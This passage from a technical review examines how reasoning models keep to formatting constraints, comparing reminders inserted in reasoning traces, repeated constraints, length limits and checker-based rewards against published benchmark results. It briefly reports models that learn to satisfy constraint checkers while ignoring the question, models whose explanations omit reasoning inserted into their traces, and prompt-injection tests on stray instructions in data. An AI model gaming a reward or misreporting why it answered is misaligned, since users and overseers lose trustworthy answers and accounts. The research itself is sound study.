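On IFEval, Wu and colleagues compared the reminder in the trace with a plain prompt and with a prompt that contained the same reminder. The second comparison is more useful because finding and restating the constraints is part of the task, and GPT-4o has already done that in the reminder. The table gives hard accuracy in per cent. The R1 models are Qwen and Llama models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

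| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Reminder in trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.08 | 60.99 | 60.99 | 62.85 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.43 | 72.83 | 75.42 | 74.31 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.43 | 75.23 | 77.08 | 77.63 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.30 | 81.33 | 82.26 | 82.44 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.56 | 62.85 | 65.43 | 66.17 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.85 | 82.07 | 80.41 | 82.44 |

Wu and colleagues report gains over plain prompting of 5.74, 4.99, 6.65 and 2.96 points for the first four models. The scores in their appendix imply a gain of 5.91 points for R1-Qwen-7B, which differs from the reported figure by the equivalent of one prompt.

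Putting the reminder in the prompt instead of the trace still gives much of the gain. For R1-Qwen-32B, it gave 4.80 of the 6.65 points. Moving the reminder into the trace added the other 1.85 points, or ten prompts out of 541. The move made no difference for R1-Qwen-7B, and R1-Llama-70B did better with the reminder in the prompt.

A gap of ten prompts is hard to distinguish from chance. Wu and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so a repeat run would give the same output, but a small change in wording can still change it. If two equally good reminders gave different results on 50 prompts, one would typically beat the other by about seven prompts by chance. The last column is somewhat better evidence that the trace matters. Adding the reminder to the trace when the prompt already contained it improved all six models, though only by 0.37 to 3.32 points.

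QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-70B follow instructions worse without a trace, as Zhao and colleagues found, so measured against direct answers they have no loss to restore. For R1-Llama-70B, the share restored can instead be measured against the model it grew out of, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with its 90.38% in the tests by Fu and colleagues:

$$\frac{80.41 - 79.85}{90.38 - 79.85} \approx 5\%.$$

By the same calculation, the reminder in the prompt restores 21% of the loss, and the two methods together restore 25%. These figures combine two sets of tests, in which the distilled model's scores differ by about a point. Even allowing for that difference, most of the instruction adherence this model lost in becoming a reasoning model did not come back.

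### Does the reminder have to name the constraint?

A generic sentence may work about as well. In *ThinkPilot*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched for one opening sentence per model and task and used it on every prompt. One such sentence tells the model to consider all requirements carefully and work step by step, but doesn't mention specific requirements about commas or word counts.

Their search is evolutionary. A language model writes a first batch of openings, and the reasoning model tries each one on a validation set containing a fifth of the benchmark. The language model then combines the strengths of the best openings into new ones and writes variants that strengthen or weaken a particular habit, such as planning before starting or voicing uncertainty. The reasoning model tests the new batch the same way, and the process repeats until scores level off. The quality of the first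 batch had little lasting effect. With R1-Qwen-32B, a weak first batch scored 73.9% on IFEval and a good one 79.2%, but after a few rounds their scores were 81.5% and 81.8%.

Li, Lin and colleagues report that their searched openings beat Thinking Intervention on IFEval, with 81.8% against 77.1% for R1-Qwen-32B and 83.6% against 82.3% for QwQ-32B. But they copied the Thinking Intervention scores from the original paper by Wu and colleagues, where the plain models had scored lower. Plain R1-Qwen-32B scored 70.43% in that paper and 75.4% in the tests by Li, Lin and colleagues. Relative to these baselines, the two methods improved R1-Qwen-32B by about the same amount, 6.4 points for the searched opening and 6.65 for Thinking Intervention's specific reminder. The reminder improved QwQ-32B more, by 2.96 points against 1.6. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either method is better.

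The searched openings had a larger effect on MultiChallenge, a test of instruction following in multi-turn conversations, where they raised QwQ-32B's score from a baseline of 35.6% to 47.5%. The gain depended on the content of the openings, and the score fell to 30.6% when the search used only habits that were rare among successful ones.

### Side effects of an early reminder

Wu and colleagues ran two indirect tests of whether an early reminder does harm, but they did not measure accuracy on problems with constraints.

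One uses SEP, a benchmark for ranking instructions. Each example has a main task and some data, and the data contains an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. In one example, the task was to explain a statute, and the data included a question about what a book is mainly made of. *Robustness* is the share of these stray instructions that the model ignores. *Utility* is the quality of its answer, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, when the data contains no stray instruction. The inserted sentence told the model to follow the instructions in the task block and none in the data block.

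With this sentence, R1-Qwen-32B's robustness rose from 34.80% to 50.20%. A reminder in the prompt raised it to 46.20%, and using both raised it to 66.40%. The reminder's position mattered more here than on IFEval, perhaps because the model encounters stray instructions while working through the data. Utility changed by at most 0.73 points in the four models of the main results, but fell by 1.47 points in R1-Llama-8B, which is reported in the appendix.

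A model could score well on robustness by ignoring every odd instruction. To test for this, Wu and colleagues moved the stray instruction into the task block, where the model should obey it. Compliance rose in most cases and never fell by more than 1.2 points. But another language model assigns the utility grade, which covers helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail as well as accuracy, so the grade might not reveal a loss on hard problems.

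In the other test, which does measure mathematics, Wu and colleagues began the reasoning trace with a sentence telling the model to solve the problem "without thinking too much" and ran 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Compared with a plain prompt, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.6% for R1-Qwen-14B and from 90.8% to 90.0% for R1-Qwen-32B, and rose from 90.0% to 90.6% for QwQ-32B. Inserting a sentence therefore doesn't necessarily disrupt the solution. But this sentence asked only for brevity, and the problems had no constraints on their answers.

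A different sentence in the same position harmed reasoning far more. Li, Lin and colleagues tested the opening that Wu and colleagues had used for safety, "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant". The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without it.

| Model | MATH-500, plain | MATH-500, with opening | AIME 2024, plain | AIME 2024, with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 89.2 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 39.6 |
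| Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 46.4 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 92.0 | 89.4 | 73.3 | 69.4 |

Opening Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a sentence unrelated to mathematics halved its correct answers on MATH-500. The sentence did more than shorten the reasoning, because the same model still solved 82.3% of these problems when Li, Lin and colleagues made it skip reasoning altogether in a separate experiment. The sentence also cut the model's compliance with harmless requests from 98.0% to 62.5%, so a general shift towards refusing or hedging might explain some of the drop in correct answers.

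The openings that Li, Lin and colleagues found when searching for ones that improve safety barely reduced math accuracy, and Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% on MATH-500 with them. The loss depends on the wording and the model, and placing text at the start of the trace does not by itself prevent it. Neither group measured math accuracy with a reminder about commas or word limits in place.

### The constraint repeated at the end

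Fu and colleagues thought that distance from the constraint causes the failures, so they tested repeating the constraint close to the answer. After the model finished its trace, they appended the word "Wait" to keep it going, then repeated the constraint from the prompt.

They tested three models on all 420 MathIF problems. Qwen3-32B improved most, with hard accuracy rising from 43.81% to 59.29%, or 65 more prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, or 19 more prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained little, with soft accuracy rising from 32.26% to 33.14%.

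Accuracy fell in all three models. The first column below gives the percentage of problems each model solved without constraints, the second with them, and the third with the constraints also repeated at the end of the reasoning trace.

| Model | No constraint | Constraint in prompt | Constraint repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.86 | 31.67 | 22.38 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 52.86 | 51.90 | 30.00 |
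| Qwen3-32B | 72.62 | 70.00 | 63.81 |

The fix lowers accuracy by 9.29, 21.90 and 6.19 points, the difference between the last two columns. Fu and colleagues call this loss modest, which is fair only for Qwen3-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B went from 218 solved problems to 126, so at least 42% of its correct answers became wrong, compared with at least 29% for the smallest model and at least 9% for Qwen3-32B.

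Share restored is not available for this experiment, because it did not include the same models answering MathIF problems directly.

The trade is worthwhile if more answers end up both correct and compliant, but Fu and colleagues do not report that number for the repeated constraint. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that correctness and compliance are unrelated. The share would then rise from 31% (0.4381 × 0.7000) to 38% (0.5929 × 0.6381) for Qwen3-32B, and fall slightly from 5.4% to 4.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On this estimate, the fix would help the large model but not the small one.

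The assumption is open to doubt. Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of four smaller models by whether they were correct and whether they followed the constraints. Answers that did both were rarer than answers that did only one, and they concluded that models often sacrifice one aim for the other. But when both rates are low, the same pattern appears even if correctness and compliance are unrelated. A model that is correct 32% of the time and compliant 17% of the time would then do both in about 5% of cases, only the first in 27% and only the second in 12%. So their sorting doesn't show a conflict within individual answers, although inserting the instructions did reduce the number of correct answers.

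### Why the costs differ

The contrast between the two experiments comes partly from what each group measured. Wu and colleagues tested adherence on IFEval, whose prompts have no correct solution to check. Fu and colleagues tested it on math problems and also checked the solutions. An early reminder might have reduced accuracy on MathIF too.

A second possibility is that compliance itself makes the problems harder. A model that must solve a contest problem in under 500 words, or in a language it rarely uses for mathematics, may make more mistakes, so a reminder that increased compliance would also increase mistakes. This could account for some of Qwen3-32B's loss, but not for that of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose correctness fell by 21.90 points while its adherence hardly changed. When the constraint first appeared in the prompt, that model's correctness fell by less than one point.

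For that model, the interruption is a better explanation. By the end of a trace the model has usually settled on an answer, and reasoning models themselves write "Wait" before rechecking a step. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined such words in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 200 mathematics problems. Continuing after a word like "wait" raised accuracy if the model had not yet found the right answer and lowered accuracy if it had. Inserting the word at the end therefore carries the most risk of losing a correct answer.

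Wang and colleagues also inserted text in the middle of the reasoning. Their system pauses the model at words such as "wait", has a second model assess the reasoning so far, and adds its advice to the trace. In a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation that had not been trained for this, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.05% to 75.23%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 22.25% to 37.24%, probably because the advice shortened traces that would otherwise have exceeded the 8,000-token window. After reinforcement learning with the interruptions in place, the model scored 90.60% on MATH-500. Interruptions therefore do not always harm accuracy, and a model can be trained to work with them, although the advice here concerned the solution and not the form of the answer.

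The scoring could also explain the lost answers. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the final result exactly matches the known one. A model that has just read a formatting rule might focus on the rule and leave out the result, or give it in a form that the comparison misses. Reading a sample of the 92 or more correct answers that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B lost would show whether this happened or the model's mathematical reasoning actually changed.

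The experiment also lacks a control in which "Wait" is followed by a neutral sentence of similar length. Fu and colleagues found elsewhere that forcing a model to continue with "Wait" alone lowers adherence, so the gains very likely come from the repeated constraint. The loss of correct answers could come from either "Wait" or the repeated constraint.

### The test of position

Wu and colleagues compared positions directly, but with safety prompts. They inserted the same sentence, about being a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, at the beginning, middle or end of R1-Qwen-32B's trace. One benchmark, XSTest, has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. When the prompt also contained a safety reminder, inserting the sentence at the beginning led the model to refuse about 70% of the harmful requests and answer about 96% of the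 harmless ones. With later insertion, it refused about 50% and answered nearly 98%. On SORRY-Bench, which contains only unsafe requests, later insertion lowered refusals by 10 to 20 points.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. That is plausible for a refusal, which is a single decision about the whole request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that this decision is largely settled before any visible reasoning, so a sentence placed after the reasoning has little left to influence. They could predict from a model's internal state at the first token whether it would refuse, with about 88% accuracy averaged over refusals and compliant answers.

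Avoiding commas is a different kind of task because the model can fail at any point in the answer, however well it has planned. A reminder close to the answer could therefore help more than an early one. Qwen3-32B gained 15 points from a late reminder, more than any gain from an early reminder on IFEval, but that was on a harder benchmark with more room to improve. The safety result gives little reason to expect early reminders to work better than late ones for constraints.

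Ri and colleagues found that existing safety interventions mostly made models refuse more in general and did not make them deliberate more. Part of the early position's advantage on harmful requests may therefore come from a broader tendency to refuse, which would also fit the two-point drop on harmless ones.

To explain their method's advantage over a reminder in the prompt, Wu and colleagues looked at attention in R1-Qwen-14B's last layer for one harmful request. Later reasoning tokens attended little to the safety sentence when it was in the prompt, and much more when it was in the trace. But the model wrote a long explanation in the first case and refused after a few sentences in the second, so the later tokens in the second case were much closer to the safety sentence and had less other text to attend to. One example can't separate the effect of putting the sentence in the trace from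 the effect of a short trace.

The missing experiment would compare inserting the same reminder early and late in the reasoning, using the same mathematics problems, constraints and models. It would measure both instruction adherence and the number of correct answers.

### Which constraints would gain most

A reminder can help only if the model would otherwise have dropped the constraint from its reasoning or answer. For counting constraints, Senthil Kumar found that the average match between trace and constraint was highest on the prompts where the model failed with reasoning but succeeded without it. On those prompts the model has already written about the rule, so a reminder at the start probably adds little. The match was much weaker for exact-form constraints, such as a ban on commas, so a reminder may help more with those.

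*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) suggests that models are most likely to break formatting rules at the end of an answer. It compares how well models follow a formatting rule alone and alongside another task, such as a math word problem. Adding the second task lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points, and Llama's compliance with a required JSON format by the same amount. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely changed. The paper's explanation is that a ban applies to every token, while a closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of tokens about something else.

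If that is right, a late reminder should help most with closing phrases and least with bans. MathIF contains both kinds of constraint, but Fu and colleagues report the effect of repetition only for all constraints together. The finding on commas seems to conflict with Senthil Kumar's, in which reasoning made comma bans harder to keep. However, the comma finding came from adding a second task, while Senthil Kumar's came from adding a reasoning trace, and a long trace may cause failures that a short word problem does not.

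### Getting a model to use inserted text

Later work has found that models do not always respond to text placed in their traces. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that when the text is a hint about a problem, the model may close its trace at once, or it may begin the next paragraph with "But" or "Actually" and return to its earlier line of thought.

The remedy has three parts. First, a rewriting step puts the hint in the model's own style. Second, each hint begins with a statement that the reasoning is not finished, then gives the model something to verify and several questions to answer. Third, for 200 tokens after the insertion, the program blocks the closing marker and a list of words that signal a change of direction. A constraint reminder could use the same techniques. The "Wait" and repeated constraint in the MathIF experiment used none of them, which may be one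 reason the three models reacted so differently.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted invented reasoning into models' traces and found that it changed their answers. When the models were asked to explain the change, over 90% of their responses in the most extreme cases didn't mention the inserted reasoning. Because a model's own account is unreliable, developers should check whether a reminder worked by comparing outputs with and without it.

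Forcing the trace to close can also cause problems. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing marker early to save tokens and found that some models kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then produced a second closing marker. A checker that reads everything after the first marker would count this leftover reasoning as part of the answer, so a comma in it could violate a no-comma constraint.

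Two other systems add material throughout the reasoning, though neither deals with constraints. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) looks up a solved problem at each step and inserts it with its solution. *RecaLLM* (2026) trains the model to copy passages word for word from its input into the trace when it needs them. Copying constraints this way would avoid interrupting the model from outside, but it requires training, as do methods that teach a model to restate its constraints on its own.

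### When the trace is out of reach

All of these methods need access to the trace while the model is writing it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that access, but users of closed models usually don't, because most providers offer no way to edit the reasoning. Wu and colleagues also see a security reason to restrict access, since an attacker could use it to make a model ignore its safety rules. A provider could still insert reminders itself, for example by turning an application's standing instructions into the first sentence of each trace.

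Users who can't insert text into the reasoning trace can put the reminder in the prompt. On IFEval, this produced about half the gain of an in-trace reminder for R1-Qwen-14B, roughly 70% for R1-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-8B, and all of it for R1-Qwen-7B. For R1-Llama-70B, it worked better than the in-trace reminder. It also leaves the reasoning uninterrupted, but neither it nor the early in-trace reminder has been tested for its effect on correct answers to constrained problems.

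## Limits on reasoning length

Shortening the reasoning trace brings the constraint closer to the answer, as repeating the constraint after the trace does, and it also saves computation. Developers can limit the trace's length while the model runs or train the model to write less. Researchers have measured adherence after such training only in a few closely related small models, where the best result was 22 more prompts satisfied out of 420. In most experiments on newer models, adherence instead rises as the models reason for longer.

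### Budget forcing

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *budget forcing*, which controls the length of the trace from outside the model. To enforce a maximum, the program running the model inserts the closing marker when the trace reaches the limit, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To enforce a minimum, the program replaces the closing marker with "Wait" if the model generates it before the minimum. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after "Wait" and finds the third.

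Their model s1-32B solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with forced continuations and 15 without. The gains levelled off at about six continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy after "Wait" could rise, fall or stay the same, and that models often just repeated earlier answers.

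Fu and colleagues used the method to test whether length harms adherence. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the primary-school problems in MathIF and made it continue between two and eight times. Soft accuracy fell steadily with more continuations. The prompts were the same each time, so harder problems can't explain the decline. But the test covers only one small model and 90 prompts. If the added text is mostly repetition, the test measures the effect of padding a trace, which may differ from the effect of reasoning for longer.

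They did not test cutting traces short, which is the half of budget forcing that could serve as a fix. Doing so would probably lower accuracy. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) compared budget forcing with a model trained to keep to a stated length. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, budget forcing scored 20 to 25 points lower on mathematics, partly because it often stopped the model in the middle of a step.

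### A cap during reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to be brief if long responses get no reward in training. Fu and colleagues continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems for three epochs. They did this four times, with maximum response lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The training program cut off any response that exceeded the maximum and gave it no reward, even if it was heading for the right answer. Otherwise the reward depended only on the final answer, so any change in adherence was a side effect.

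The table gives the results in per cent, along with the number of MathIF prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint. The mathematics column averages scores on five benchmarks without added constraints.

| Maximum length in training | Hard accuracy | Prompts out of 420 | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.14 | 72 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1k | 19.05 | 80 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
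| 2k | 16.43 | 69 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4k | 16.91 | 71 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8k | 14.29 | 60 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

In Fu and colleagues' results, soft accuracy falls with every increase in the cap. Hard accuracy, the other measure of adherence, rises slightly between 2k and 4k, and mathematics performance falls slightly between 4k and 8k. These two changes are exceptions to the clear trend they describe, in which a higher cap improves mathematics and lowers both measures of adherence.

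Only the 1k cap raised hard accuracy above its starting value. Each point gained cost almost four points of mathematics:

$$\frac{36.13 - 28.73}{19.05 - 17.14} = \frac{7.40}{1.91} \approx 3.9.$$

Hard accuracy was 4.76 points higher with the 1k cap than with the 8k cap, but the mathematics score was 11.09 points lower, a loss of about 2.3 points for each point gained.

These trade-off estimates are very rough because the gains are so small. The 1k cap improved on the starting model by eight prompts. With 420 prompts, a hard accuracy near 17% has a standard error of nearly eight prompts, so the improvement could easily be chance. The 20-prompt gap between the 1k and 8k caps is better evidence, but is still less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

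The 4k cap may be the most useful of the four. It produced the highest mathematics score and satisfied only one prompt fewer than the starting model. If the 12 prompts lost under the 8k cap count as the cost of training with long responses, the 4k cap restored

$$\frac{16.91 - 14.29}{17.14 - 14.29} = \frac{2.62}{2.85} \approx 92\%$$

of that loss, with no accuracy cost. But the starting model had already learned to reason, so this figure leaves out any adherence it lost earlier, and it rests on 11 prompts.

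The 1k cap reduced accuracy most on the hardest problems. Accuracy fell from 28.33% to 14.27% on AIME 2024 and from 21.15% to 11.67% on AIME 2025, but barely changed on Minerva, another of the five benchmarks. A likely reason is that few AIME solutions fit into 1,000 tokens. If every sampled solution to a problem exceeds the limit, they all earn zero reward and that problem gives GRPO no training signal, while short solutions to easier problems still earn rewards.

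### Training a model to obey a budget

A training cap applies the same limit to every problem, and users can't change it later. Aggarwal and Welleck instead trained their L1 models to follow a limit stated in the prompt. They added the sentence "Think for $n$ tokens" to each mathematics problem, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If the model writes $n_y$ tokens, the reward for the first version, L1-Exact, is

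$$r = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|n - n_y|,$$

where $\mathbb{I}(\text{correct})$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. Correctness therefore outweighs length unless the model misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens.

The second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as an upper limit:

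$$r = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n - n_y) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With the same $\alpha$, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. Unlike a sharp cut-off, this gradual penalty gives the model a signal about how far over the limit it went.

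The average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but missed it by 20 to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of task. Individual responses can miss by more, because responses that are too long and too short cancel out in the average. L1-Exact scored about one point lower on mathematics than a control model with the same origin and no length target, while L1-Max matched the control.

Stating a budget has much less effect on reasoning length without such training. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on primary-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy was about the same at every budget. Some developers have therefore adopted the L1 rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward, then about 100 with the maximum reward,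 using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

The MathIF results include both L1 models and the model they came from, which Aggarwal and Welleck identify as DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Its developers made it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by reinforcement learning with a context of 24,000 tokens. The table gives the MathIF scores in per cent.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correct, no constraints | Correct, with constraints |
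|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 52.86 | 31.67 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.52 | 34.52 | 58.10 | 36.19 |
| L1-Exact | 19.76 | 39.60 | 53.81 | 42.86 |
| L1-Max | 19.76 | 39.40 | 55.48 | 45.71 |

Each L1 model satisfied every constraint on 83 prompts, compared with 61 for DeepScaleR. With constraints in the prompt, L1-Exact was also 6.67 points more accurate than DeepScaleR, and L1-Max was 9.52 points more accurate. On the same problems without constraints, they were less accurate than DeepScaleR, by 4.29 and 2.62 points respectively. Someone who always attaches constraints would therefore have gained in both constraint adherence and accuracy by using the L1 models.

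The extra adherence came almost entirely from the harder problems. On the 90 primary-school problems, DeepScaleR satisfied every constraint 24 times, L1-Exact 25 times and L1-Max 22 times. On the 90 olympiad problems, the counts were 7, 16 and 15. One would expect this if long traces cause failures, since hard problems usually produce the longest traces.

However, L1's advantage on both measures could come from finishing more of its answers. Fu and colleagues allowed each model at most 16,384 tokens per response. A model that is still reasoning at that point never gives an answer, so it gets the problem wrong and probably breaks constraints such as a required closing phrase. L1 models learned to write at most about 4,000 tokens and should rarely reach the limit. If DeepScaleR often reached it, L1's advantage could be weak evidence of how well either model remembers a constraint. Counting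 the unfinished responses would settle this.

L1's training also rewarded the model for following an instruction in the prompt, which might carry over to other instructions. The control model without a length target would help separate this effect from the effect of the shorter training context, but it is not among the 23 models tested on MathIF.

### The disagreement about trace length

Fu and colleagues compared adherence across traces of different lengths and found that it fell as traces grew. Li and colleagues instead subtracted each prompt's score without reasoning from its score with reasoning, and found no meaningful correlation between that difference and trace length. Their measure removes much of the effect of difficulty, because a prompt that the model fails both with and without reasoning has a difference of zero, however long the trace.

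Problem difficulty could account for a large part of the MathIF pattern. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy problems and satisfies the constraints 70% of the time, and writes 10,000 tokens on hard problems and satisfies them 20% of the time. Sorting its outputs by length would show a steep decline in constraint satisfaction even if length had no effect. Hard accuracy did fall on harder problems for the three models that Fu and colleagues sorted this way. Qwen3-32B's fell from 73.33% on primary-school problems to 18.33% on AIME, and the other two models each lost more than 20 points.

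Not every model follows this pattern. OlympicCoder-32B scored 36.67% on the primary-school problems and 38.33% on AIME, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 15.56% and 18.33%. Measuring their trace lengths would help test whether length alone lowers adherence. It can't be the only cause if their traces grow on harder problems as much as those of other models.

A statistical correction could also help. *ReasonIF* (2025), which tests instructions about the reasoning trace itself, addressed a similar problem with a partial correlation, which measures how two variables correlate after removing the influence of a third, in this case length. An analysis of MathIF could remove the influence of difficulty in the same way.

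The choice of models matters too. Li and colleagues report correlations for 13 models on two benchmarks, all between −0.176 and 0.153. The two most negative, −0.176 and −0.161 on IFEval, belong to the two R1 distillations, the only models in that table built specifically to write long traces. With 541 prompts, correlations of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but length would account for only about 3% of the variation. The same two models show almost no correlation on ComplexBench. Most of the other models reasoned only because they were prompted to, and their traces were probably too short to show what happens after thousands of tokens.

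Senthil Kumar correlated the length of the reasoning trace with success on single constraints in Qwen3 models, which have built-in reasoning. The correlation was −0.10 for counting constraints and +0.18 for exact-form ones. If distance from the prompt made models forget constraints, both correlations should be negative. But the figures pool five model sizes, so they may partly reflect differences between the models.

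The "Wait" test and the training caps change reasoning length while the test prompts stay the same, so differences in prompt difficulty don't confound the results. Both suggest that longer traces do some harm, at least in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they don't show what happens when a model reasons for longer by design.

### Reasoning effort in newer models

Many current models have an effort setting that changes how much they reason, and varying it is a more natural test than forced continuation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations of 4 to 10 user turns that gradually introduce up to three constraints. A program checks whether the final response satisfies all of them. On 1,245 such conversations, GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. Its average response grew from 767 tokens at low effort to 4,088 at high.

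Switching reasoning on had a similar effect. The pass rate rose 12 points from 16.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and about 15 points from 22.3% for Qwen3.5 27B. Average output grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Reasoning did not reduce these models' adherence on this test, and a strict limit on its length would probably make them worse.

The distance between a constraint and the response did not seem to matter either. Xu and colleagues found that models satisfied constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response. This weakens the idea that intervening text makes models less likely to follow a constraint, although earlier turns of a conversation may interfere less than long mathematical reasoning.

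Differences in constraint type probably explain part of the contrast with MathIF. ComplexIF takes its constraints from IFBench, and many of them require planning, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning helps with similar constraints and hurts with exact-form ones, which are common in MathIF. The subject of the reasoning may also matter, since a model answering an everyday request can spend thousands of tokens on the constraints, while most of the trace for a contest problem goes to the mathematics.

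Increasing reasoning effort does not always improve instruction adherence. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models on conflicting instructions with different priorities. GPT-5.4's score rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort, but two Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, then recovered at medium and high. With reasoning off, the Claude models still worked through the conflicts in their responses, so that setting did not truly test answering without reasoning. They stopped doing this at low effort.

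ComplexIF scores only the constraints, so it does not show how effort affects correctness. The model page for ByteDance Seed's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* (2025) covers both adherence and correctness, though on separate tasks. The instruction-tuned model in that series accepts a token budget and periodically writes into its trace how many tokens it has used and how many remain. As the budget grows, its scores on AIME and a programming benchmark improve, while its IFEval score fluctuates without a clear trend. ByteDance Seed notes that the model's traces on IFEval are short. On these tests, a tighter budget would reduce the number of correct answers without reliably improving adherence.

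## Rewards from constraint checkers

The length limits above changed adherence mostly as a side effect, because length was the only constraint rewarded. A more direct fix is to reward the model for meeting its other constraints too. The programs that check benchmark answers, for example for commas, can also score training samples. This training has raised IFEval scores by up to 16 points, often with little measured loss in mathematics. But some models also learn to satisfy the checker while ignoring the question.

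### From checks to a reward

For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a checker tests each one against each constraint. A formula turns the results into one score per answer. GRPO then uses the scores to update the model.

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in lowercase, without commas and in fewer than 100 words, and the model writes four answers. The reward for each answer could be the share of constraints it satisfies, or it could be 1 if the answer satisfies all three and 0 otherwise. The advantages in the table come from the GRPO formula given earlier.

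| Answer | Lowercase | No commas | Under 100 words | Share | Advantage | All-or-nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the reward is the share of constraints met, training favours A, discourages D and has no direct effect on B and C. The all-or-nothing reward is equally low for B, C and D. If A were not in the group, the all-or-nothing reward would give no training signal, while the share would still favour B and C over D. Neither reward depends on whether the answer explains photosynthesis.

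### A bonus for the reasoning markers

The weakest reward in this family is the 0.1 bonus that Fu and colleagues gave for using the reasoning markers, without checking the answer's form. It restored about 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's lost adherence but lowered the model's accuracy by 3.59 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by a similar amount, 3.41 points.

The bonus hardly affected the two mathematics-specialised models, which had little adherence to recover. Before they were trained to reason, each satisfied every constraint on only about 40 of the 420 MathIF prompts.

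It is unclear why rewarding markers should help with commas or word limits. Fu and colleagues suggest a clear boundary between reasoning and answer may help, since in their tests, models without markers generally followed constraints worse than models of similar size that had them.

The drop in mathematics performance may come from the way GRPO scales rewards. If all four outputs for a problem are wrong and only one has the markers, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the output with markers gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would. On problems the model can't yet solve, the small bonus would count as much as correctness does on other problems. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

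### Training on many checkable constraints

Alongside IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues published IF-RLVR, a training method that rewards a model for satisfying constraints. They took requests from a public fine-tuning dataset and added up to five or six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. They used a list of known conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts.

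If a prompt has $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if not, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ set how much that constraint counts. With equal weights, GRPO's scaling makes this equivalent to the share of constraints satisfied.

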